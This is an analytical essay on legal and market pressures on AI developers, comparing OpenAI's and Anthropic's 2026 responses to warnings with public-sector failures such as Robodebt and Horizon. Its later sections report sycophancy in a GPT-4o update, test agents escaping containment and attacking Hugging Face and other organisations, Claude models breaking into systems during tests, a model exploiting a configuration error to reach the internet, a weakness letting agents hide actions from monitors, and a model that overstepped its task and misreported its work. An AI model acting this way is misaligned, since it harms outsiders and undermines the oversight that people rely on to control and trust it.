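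Monitoring users creates a similar problem, because a company that never looks at dangerous conversations leaves much less evidence of what it knew. Edelson (2026), the law firm that represents the Raines, has also filed lawsuits over a mass shooting. The complaints allege that OpenAI failed to act on the shooter's conversations, and again did nothing when the shooter opened a second account. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Altman apologised publicly. Few people would want developers to avoid monitoring for that reason, so a court needs to distinguish between a company that monitors imperfectly and one that finds a danger and disregards it.

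Lawyers can also keep a warning out of court by making it part of confidential legal advice, as the Post Office did with the follow-up to the Swift review. Telling a lawyer a fact does not make the fact confidential, but a plaintiff may find it much harder to discover who knew it.

### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Deterrence also depends on whether the company can pay. Nobody can collect more than the company has, so its expected liability is p × d × min(H, A). Here p is the chance that the flaw causes the harm, H is the harm, A is the company's assets, and min(H, A) is the smaller of the two. The figures below are invented, except for the assets, which are close to the cash Anthropic probably had after it went public.

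| | Ordinary flaw | Catastrophic flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm (p) | 10% | 0.1% |
| Chance that a court holds the company responsible (d) | 50% | 90% |
| Harm (H) | $200 million | $20 trillion |
| Assets (A) | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| Expected harm (p × H) | $20 million | $20 billion |
| Expected liability | $10 million | $180 million |
| Expected liability per dollar of expected harm | 50 cents | 0.9 cents |

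With the ordinary flaw, the company would pay up to $10 million to remove the danger, half of what removing it is worth to everyone. With the catastrophic flaw, it would pay up to $180 million for a precaution worth $20 billion. If the possible harm doubled to $40 trillion, the company's expected liability would stay at $180 million. Relative to the benefit, the legal incentive is weakest where a precaution would do the most good, even though the catastrophic case assumes that victims are much more likely to win.

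*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Steven Shavell, 1986) found that negligence can work better than strict liability when a company cannot pay in full. Suppose a precaution costs $150 million and halves the chance of catastrophe, from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent. Under strict liability, it lowers the company's expected liability from $180 million to $90 million, so the company doesn't take it. Under negligence, a company that has taken reasonable care owes nothing, so the precaution removes the full $180 million and is worth its cost. But if the precaution cost $1 billion, the company would reject it under either rule, even though it would reduce the expected harm by $10 billion.

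A company's value may be a better measure of what it stands to lose than its cash. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion to its shareholders in late November 2026, and a catastrophe could wipe that out. Using this figure for A raises the expected liability to $1.35 billion, which is a much stronger incentive but still just under 7 cents per dollar of expected harm. Victims would receive far less than $1.5 trillion, because the business would lose most of its value and suppliers with long contracts would also claim what was left. If the catastrophe destroyed the courts, d would be zero.

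One company's carelessness can also cause heavy losses for its rivals, however careful they have been. Boston 25 News reports Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any developer's model could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation for the whole industry. The company that caused the incident would not have to compensate its competitors for their losses. This risk may encourage developers to watch one another.

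### Insurers and other remedies

An insurer that covers a developer's liability has a reason to inspect its safety work and charge more if it is poor. But Shavell pointed out that a company has little reason to insure against losses it could never pay. A government could make insurance compulsory, but only if insurers were willing to sell it. Anthropic warned in its flotation filing that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, "may have sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident, CBS News reports. Insurance could not cover human extinction, because nobody would be left to claim, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent.

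Anthropic's statement is weaker evidence than an independent study of the insurance market, because the company has a legal incentive to list every danger to investors. But the statement also goes against the company's commercial interest, and the arithmetic supports it. The usual precedent is the American nuclear industry. Reactor owners must buy private insurance and contribute to a common pool, which together provide roughly $16 billion for an accident. The law caps their liability at that level and leaves Congress to decide how to handle any further harm. A similar arrangement for AI would compensate victims of medium-sized disasters. For larger ones, it would make the state the insurer of last resort, which would lower L for the companies just as the soft budget constraint does for a public agency.

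The law professor Gabriel Weil suggested in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts charge companies for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have become a much larger one, the court would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk. In the example above, the expected harm from a catastrophe is $20 billion. If there were a 50 per cent chance of a smaller accident that let a court charge the company first, damages of $40 billion, which the company could pay, would give an expected liability of $20 billion. However, judges would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and the US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the victim's compensation.

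### Doubts about product liability

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell questioned whether product liability is worth having for widely sold products. They argued that companies already have a reason to make such products safe, because customers avoid dangerous ones and regulators set standards, and that many victims can recover their losses from their own insurance. They estimated that each dollar paid to a victim comes with about another dollar of legal and administrative costs, and they found little evidence that liability had made cars or small aircraft safer.

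John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied the same year in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that this overstated what markets and regulators achieve. They also thought it missed a purpose of the law, which is to let people hold companies accountable for injuring them.

Legal costs varied widely in the public cases. The second Robodebt settlement allows up to about 25 cents for lawyers, administration and the funder for every dollar that reaches claimants, excluding the Commonwealth's own legal costs. In the Bates settlement, nearly £4 went to the claimants' lawyers and funders for every £1 that reached a postmaster. But the Bates case also uncovered the scandal, and much larger compensation schemes followed, so it supports Polinsky and Shavell less strongly than the settlement figures alone suggest.

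Their argument is also weakest for the most worrying uses of AI. It depends on customers recognising danger and regulators knowing what standards to set, but the victims of an attack by somebody else's AI agent never chose its supplier, and no regulator has a tested standard for preventing such attacks. Liability is therefore needed more in these cases, but a plaintiff will also find it harder to prove that the developer caused the harm.

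### Where the law puts more pressure on developers

When its product physically injures an identifiable user, an AI developer faces more legal risk than the public agencies did. The conversation logs show what the chatbot wrote, a lawyer may take the case for a share of the damages, and a complaint can reach court within months. This raises d in a way that matters to managers, because they are still in their jobs when the case is filed. The company pays from its own funds, and executives who own shares bear part of the loss.

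The sums are still small for companies of this size. Damages of $942 million, which the states won from Meta, would be about 0.06 per cent of Anthropic's market value in late November and less than a third of the estimated cost of delaying a major model for three months. Hundreds of successful claims or a court order to redesign the product could change that. For now, these lawsuits are more likely to make a company add safeguards for teenagers than cancel a launch.

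Developers face less legal pressure than agencies over the kind of harm Robodebt caused. Suppose a welfare department relies on a commercial AI model and, because of the model's errors, collects money from 400,000 people who don't owe it. The department must refund what it took. The developer has nothing to refund, and American courts seldom award negligence damages for purely financial losses to people who had no contract with the defendant. The new European directive also excludes such losses. The department might sue the developer under their contract, but these contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability, and a department that had itself ignored warnings would have a weak case.

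Developers' liability for deliberate misuse is more doubtful. The lawsuits over shootings and attempted murder will test whether a developer is responsible when a customer commits the crime, and juries may sympathize with the victims. The threat of damages is a weak deterrent against catastrophe for both agencies and developers. A government can usually raise the money, but the people who made the decision do not pay it. A developer's owners could lose their whole investment, and most of the harm would still fall on other people.

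## What AI developers did when warned

Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly made enough decisions after being warned that those decisions can be compared with the pressures on them. OpenAI is known to have gone ahead despite warnings more often, partly because more of its staff have talked to reporters. Both companies held things back in 2026, mostly after their own systems had broken into other people's computers.

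### Three times OpenAI went ahead

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, on 13 May 2024. That July, three unnamed employees told the Washington Post that the company had rushed the safety tests to meet the date. One said the company "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", according to Ayag's summary of the Post's report for the news site Rappler. Lindsey Held, a spokeswoman, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. The company had people in several cities ready to run tests, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

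Both sides could be right, because a company can run every test it planned and still leave itself no time to act on a bad result. In the rule V + S > p × d × L, a fixed launch date raises S before anyone has measured p. The hurry seems to have done little damage this time, since OpenAI's fuller safety report, published that August, rated none of the model's severe risks above medium on the company's own scale. But the employees were complaining that the party came before the results, and that complaint still holds even though the results were good.

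The second decision concerned an update to the same model in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some of the expert testers who chat with each new version before launch thought this one felt slightly off. However, the automated test results were good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. No test measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI relied on the favourable results, began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had recognised that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Users had meanwhile reported that ChatGPT endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication and praised a deliberately absurd business idea, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025).

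The users' approval was a symptom of the update's tendency to flatter them. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. It then counted trial users' approval as a reason to launch. Managers under no commercial pressure could have made the same mistake, so the episode is weak evidence that pressure overrode a warning. However, Georgetown Law cites a Financial Times report from the same month that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing, which is a sign of haste. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over bad behaviour even if the only evidence was testers' judgement.

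In the third case, two employees emailed top executives in 2026 to say OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, the New York Times reported in an article carried by DT Next. The executives replied that the tests had to go forward as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the workers, the company added no new security measures. Months later, in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other organisations. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said OpenAI took such reports seriously and had internal channels for them. His published comments did not dispute the emails. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its reporters had seen the messages.

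Of the AI cases, this one most closely resembles Robodebt, where officials kept quiet about their doubts because they felt a need to "just get it done". The executives addressed only S, the loss from being late, and did not say whether the employees were right about p. The employees were asking for a way to notice attacks, though better monitoring might not have prevented this one. Outsiders also had trouble getting through to the company. Patrick Wardle, whose non-profit found a flaw that could expose a user's private chats, said his report languished until he contacted friends at the company. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and paid the group $500.

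### OpenAI's pauses and the model it didn't release

Axios reported that OpenAI announced on 18 August that, after the July attack, it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on models meant for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the company's highest danger rating, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, with extra safeguards. The pause delayed training by weeks, but the company still had its most capable model on sale within two months of the attack.

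The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after its monitors caught one using a configuration error to get limited internet access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises the rest of the statement. OpenAI now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools, trains them without live internet access, and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It admitted that isolated test environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

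The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of their test environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws. The article also says that a review earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The two employees had evidently complained about a real problem. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

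On 28 September OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI's own researchers had raised these concerns. Jain said a model that persists when it meets an obstacle is more useful but also more likely to overstep. OpenAI had promised 17 months earlier, in 2025, to block launches of this sort.

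OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after announcing that it had scrapped version 6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was days before Anthropic's flotation. OpenAI had planned to release 6.1 in October, so its customers got a new Astra between two and a half and seven weeks late. Such a delay costs money, but much less than cancelling a product line. Nobody outside the company can tell from its announcements whether 6.2 met the standard that 6.1 missed or whether seven weeks was as long as OpenAI was willing to wait. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) objects to a private company making this decision by itself.

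### Anthropic's two rounds of holding back

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests. It found the break-ins by reviewing 141,006 test runs, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic frena las evaluaciones externas de IA tras incidentes de ciberseguridad* (2026). The company then stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks and its own tests more briefly. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that it resumed them with a filter that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person, and moved about 150 product engineers to security work. Some of its reinforcement learning environments were still closed at the end of August, awaiting a manual review or better detection. Anthropic had earlier said it would not need to pause if it followed its own safety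 rules, according to Mills and Sabin's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

No new incident preceded the second round of measures. In an essay of 30 November, Dario Amodei described three. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened its controls. It had also moved the start of pre-training for its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. Press reports sometimes conflated these measures. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports a six-week delay to the release, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* and Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI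 model to January* report that the six-week delay was to training, which fits the move from November to January.

Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where only a few months separate the leading American developers. In the meantime, more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, are moving to safety projects. The company will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research later ones. These steps cost Anthropic something, and it announced them without waiting for its rivals to agree, 11 days after selling shares to the public, when a company has an obvious reason to look fast. But a pause in training frees chips that Anthropic can rent to waiting customers, so the delay may cost little at first, and outsiders can't check whether the run would have been delayed anyway. The open-ended pause on releases is probably more expensive. The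 limit on employees' use is the most informative measure, because few outsiders would have known if Anthropic had kept using the model.

### Before harm or after it

The restoration of the old GPT-4o, OpenAI's August pause and Anthropic's pause in testing all came after outsiders had suffered some harm or intrusion. OpenAI's September pause followed a breach that the company says it contained, and nobody has reported damage from it. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the summer pauses at both companies as responses to unauthorised actions on the internet. Only the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's November measures came before any known breach or harm involving the models concerned.

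Even those came after the July attack. Perhaps managers learned from the incidents that the warnings were right, which would mean p rose. But by late September newspapers, outside investigators and the Federal Trade Commission were also looking into both companies, so anyone who shipped a bad model was much more likely to be caught (d) and had more to lose (L). Either explanation would fit the same decisions. A quiet year would help to distinguish them, because managers who had changed their estimate of the danger would keep delaying models after reporters lost interest.

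### Customers who complain or leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people let down by an organisation can leave it or stay and complain. Robodebt's victims and the postmasters could not easily leave, and complaining got them little. The Post Office told many postmasters that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon.

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in early 2025, and the April update reached all of them within two days. Users could post their strangest conversations and find that strangers had had similar ones. Thousands of them had screenshots, so OpenAI could not dismiss their complaints as individual mistakes, as an agency can when it tells one complainant that she has misread her payslip.

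Hugging Face was in an even stronger position, although it was a victim of OpenAI's agents rather than a dissatisfied customer. Unlike a student with a false debt, it had security staff who could recognise an intrusion. It announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

Users don't always push for safety, however. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying subscribers within days because so many people protested at losing a model they found warmer. Some of them were attached to the quality that had worried the testers in April. Users also rarely complain about a harmful product they enjoy, and their parents may notice the harm too late. Teenagers who talked for hours to companions from Character.AI, a smaller company, mostly did not complain. The company barred under-18s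 from open-ended conversations in November 2025, 13 months after Megan Garcia sued over her son's death.

### Staff who resign and talk

AI researchers can put pressure on an employer in ways that a compliance officer cannot. Few people know how to train a frontier model, rivals will hire most of those who resign, and some researchers own enough shares that they don't need to work. Colleen Taylor didn't have this leverage when she told her superiors at Human Services that they were ignoring evidence against the debts, because the department could run Robodebt without her.

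This leverage has worked on narrow questions. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI made departing staff promise not to criticise it if they wanted to keep their shares, and within about a week the company released them from the promise. That June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for a right to warn the public. The effect on decisions about models is harder to establish. On Tuesday 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that its work and its competitors' could destroy humanity. Colleagues publicly backed him, including Drake Thomas, who wrote that he would give up his shares for a slightly better chance of survival. *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, a Wall Street Journal article published by Hindustan Times, reports that by Saturday the heads of four leading AI companies had each agreed that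 development should slow down. But two more disclosures about rogue agents came out that week, so the executives had other reasons to speak.

In late November, Axios published the broadest account of staff opinion so far, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even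 at a cost.

Two dozen people is a lot for one article, but it is a small share of the thousands who work at the two companies. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter, and "many" could mean a tenth of the researchers or most of them. Anthropic's spokesperson had already mentioned a delay to pre-training in the reply to Axios, so the company made that decision before the story came out, and the article should not be credited with the announcement six days later.

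OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). They had been arguing internally against new designs that might make models harder to monitor. OpenAI suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that security staff had asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of their chats were set to delete themselves. OpenAI said it had fired them for breaking clear rules on sensitive information and "not for raising safety concerns". The three denied the leak and said the company had never told them in writing what they had mishandled.

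An AI company has secrets that a competitor would pay for, and it would have to enforce its rules against a safety researcher who gave them away. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the three safety researchers it fired did this. The dismissals may discourage others from speaking openly, whatever the reason for them. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worries that "employees will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". About seven weeks later, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, who are supposed to learn about its models partly by talking to the researchers and engineers who build them.

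### Years, weeks and days

The intervals below run from the first documented warning to the first real halt. Choosing both dates took some judgment. Horizon was never halted, for example, so its interval ends when the Post Office largely stopped using it to prosecute people.

| Case | First documented warning | Halt | Time between | Harm to outsiders before the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 1998, internal criticism of the code | 2013, most prosecutions end | About 15 years | Yes |
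| Robodebt | November 2014, legal advice | November 2019, debts based only on averaging end | 5 years | Yes |
| Dutch childcare benefits | March 2017, Palmen's memo | November 2019, compulsory recovery suspended | 2 years 8 months | Yes |
| British visa-sorting tool | 2017, official inspector | August 2020, tool suspended | About 3 years | Yes |
| England's exam grades | July 2020, parliamentary committee | 17 August 2020, grades replaced | 5 weeks | Yes, for 4 days |
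| Character.AI and under-18s | October 2024, Garcia's lawsuit | November 2025, open-ended chats end | 13 months | Yes |
| GPT-4o update | Shortly before 24 April 2025, testers | 28 April 2025, rollback begins | Days or weeks | Yes, for several days |
| OpenAI's monitoring of tests | Months before July 2026, staff emails | By August 2026, some training paused | Several months | Yes |
| Claude's break-ins | July 2026, review of test runs | By August 2026, outside tests paused | Days or weeks | Yes |
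| OpenAI model reaching the internet | 20 September 2026, monitors | 20 September 2026, training paused | Same day | None reported |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By September 2026, internal tests | 28 September 2026, release cancelled | Unknown | None known from this model |

Anthropic's November delay is missing because the company says that no particular incident prompted it, so there is no warning to count from.

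The Dutch interval depends heavily on what counts as a warning. Counting from the State Advocate's 2009 advice would make it about ten years. Most of the AI intervals are much shorter. The two longest, for OpenAI's monitoring and Character.AI, are also the only two whose starting date came from someone other than the company.

### Public bodies that reversed quickly

Comparing AI developers only with Robodebt, Horizon and the Dutch affair makes the developers look better than they should, because it leaves out cases like the summer of 2020, when two British governments abandoned an algorithm within days.

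The pandemic had closed schools, so there were no exams. In England teachers estimated each pupil's A-level grades, which decide university places, and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then used a statistical model to assign grades by fitting each school's ranking to its results in earlier years. A very able pupil could miss out on a top grade because nobody at her school had received one before. *Getting the grades they've earned*, a House of Commons Education Committee report published on 11 July, warned that the system might disadvantage some groups of pupils. The government went ahead. On 13 August about 39 per cent of grades came out lower than the teachers' estimates, and pupils demonstrated outside the education ministry. On 17 August the government gave pupils the teachers' grade wherever it was higher. Scotland had already lowered grades, faced protests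 and reversed its decision within seven days.

The visa-sorting tool is a useful contrast because the same British government stopped it in the same month. From 2015 the Home Office used software to rate visa applications green, amber or red, partly by nationality. In 2017 the official inspector of borders warned that the rating could in effect become the decision. The Home Office suspended the tool only in August 2020, after campaigners took the department to court. Rejected applicants lived abroad, had no vote in Britain and did not know how the software had rated them.

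Some agencies also stop before they harm anyone, but such cases seldom become well known. In 2015, New Zealand officials proposed a study that would give newborn babies a risk score for abuse and then wait to see whether the predictions came true. The social development minister, Anne Tolley, refused, and wrote on the papers that these were children and not lab rats. She had almost nothing to lose by stopping the study, since no budget depended on it and she had never defended it in public, whereas a newspaper story about babies left in danger could have ended her career.

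### Does a voice matter more than ownership?

Public or private ownership is a poor predictor of how long these systems went on doing harm. The exam grades and the visa tool were both public, but the grades lasted four days after they began doing harm and the visa tool lasted about five years. OpenAI and Character.AI are both private, but OpenAI took four days to act and Character.AI took 13 months. A better predictor is whether the harm was visible and the people harmed could make themselves heard. The pupils had articulate parents with votes, and the ChatGPT users had a huge audience. Welfare recipients, foreign applicants and accused postmasters had neither, and officials could often treat them as suspects. In the rule, d rises quickly when victims can make themselves heard.

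Timing seems to matter almost as much as status. Hundreds of thousands of pupils received their results on the same morning and could compare them within hours, just as ChatGPT's users all received the update within two days. The department sent Robodebt letters week after week to people who did not know one another. If it had sent them all to the same people on one day in September 2016, the minister might have faced a crisis within days.

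A good rival explanation is that the quick reversals were easy to make. The teachers' grades were already on file, and OpenAI still had the previous version of GPT-4o. Neither the government in England nor OpenAI had to refund years of payments or reopen criminal convictions. England's reversal did cause trouble, because the share of top grades jumped and universities had to find extra places, but the government could cope with that. Robodebt's managers would have had to give up most of their promised savings. The two explanations partly overlap, because a decision is easier to reverse when complaints arrive early. Had the pupils' protests taken three years to reach ministers, some pupils would have lost their university places for good and claimed compensation.

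Neither public anger nor the ease of giving up a model fully explains the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. No user had tried it, so none could complain. OpenAI had a successor ready within weeks, which made the model easier to give up, but the company also had to believe its own test results. Public anger can't replace that belief. The employees who warned about monitoring in 2026 couldn't point to anyone who had been injured, and for the largest dangers, it may be too late to act by the time victims can speak.

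### Records that the companies keep

The dates for Robodebt come from an inquiry that could compel witnesses and seize emails, while most of the AI dates come from the companies' own announcements. If government statements were the only record of Robodebt, the first clear warning might appear to be the Solicitor-General's advice of September 2019, two months before the halt rather than five years. OpenAI's same-day response on 20 September would likewise be slower than it appears if someone had warned about that configuration error earlier. OpenAI's own review that month found other cases of unauthorised internet access that the company had missed at the time.

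A table of halts also leaves out every warning that didn't lead to one. Suppose a developer receives ten serious warnings, acts on three within a month and ignores the other seven. Only the three appear in the table, so the company seems to respond quickly. The other seven may not become known for years, just as Horizon's bugs became known long after its roll-out. ChatGPT was released only in November 2022, so no warning about it could have gone unheeded for as long as the warnings about Robodebt did.

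Disclosure also varies between companies. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May 2026, but that Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal reporter had asked about it. OpenAI and Anthropic fill most of the rows because they have published more and their staff talk more. A developer that published nothing and whose staff didn't talk would be absent. With so few cases, moving one date or adding one concealed warning could reverse any ranking of companies against agencies.

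Outside assessors could eventually supply better dates. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements under which they will see some of OpenAI's monitoring systems, source code and technical documents, and METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The assessors would also need to see who warned whom and when, and be free to publish that information. After the earlier pilot, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.
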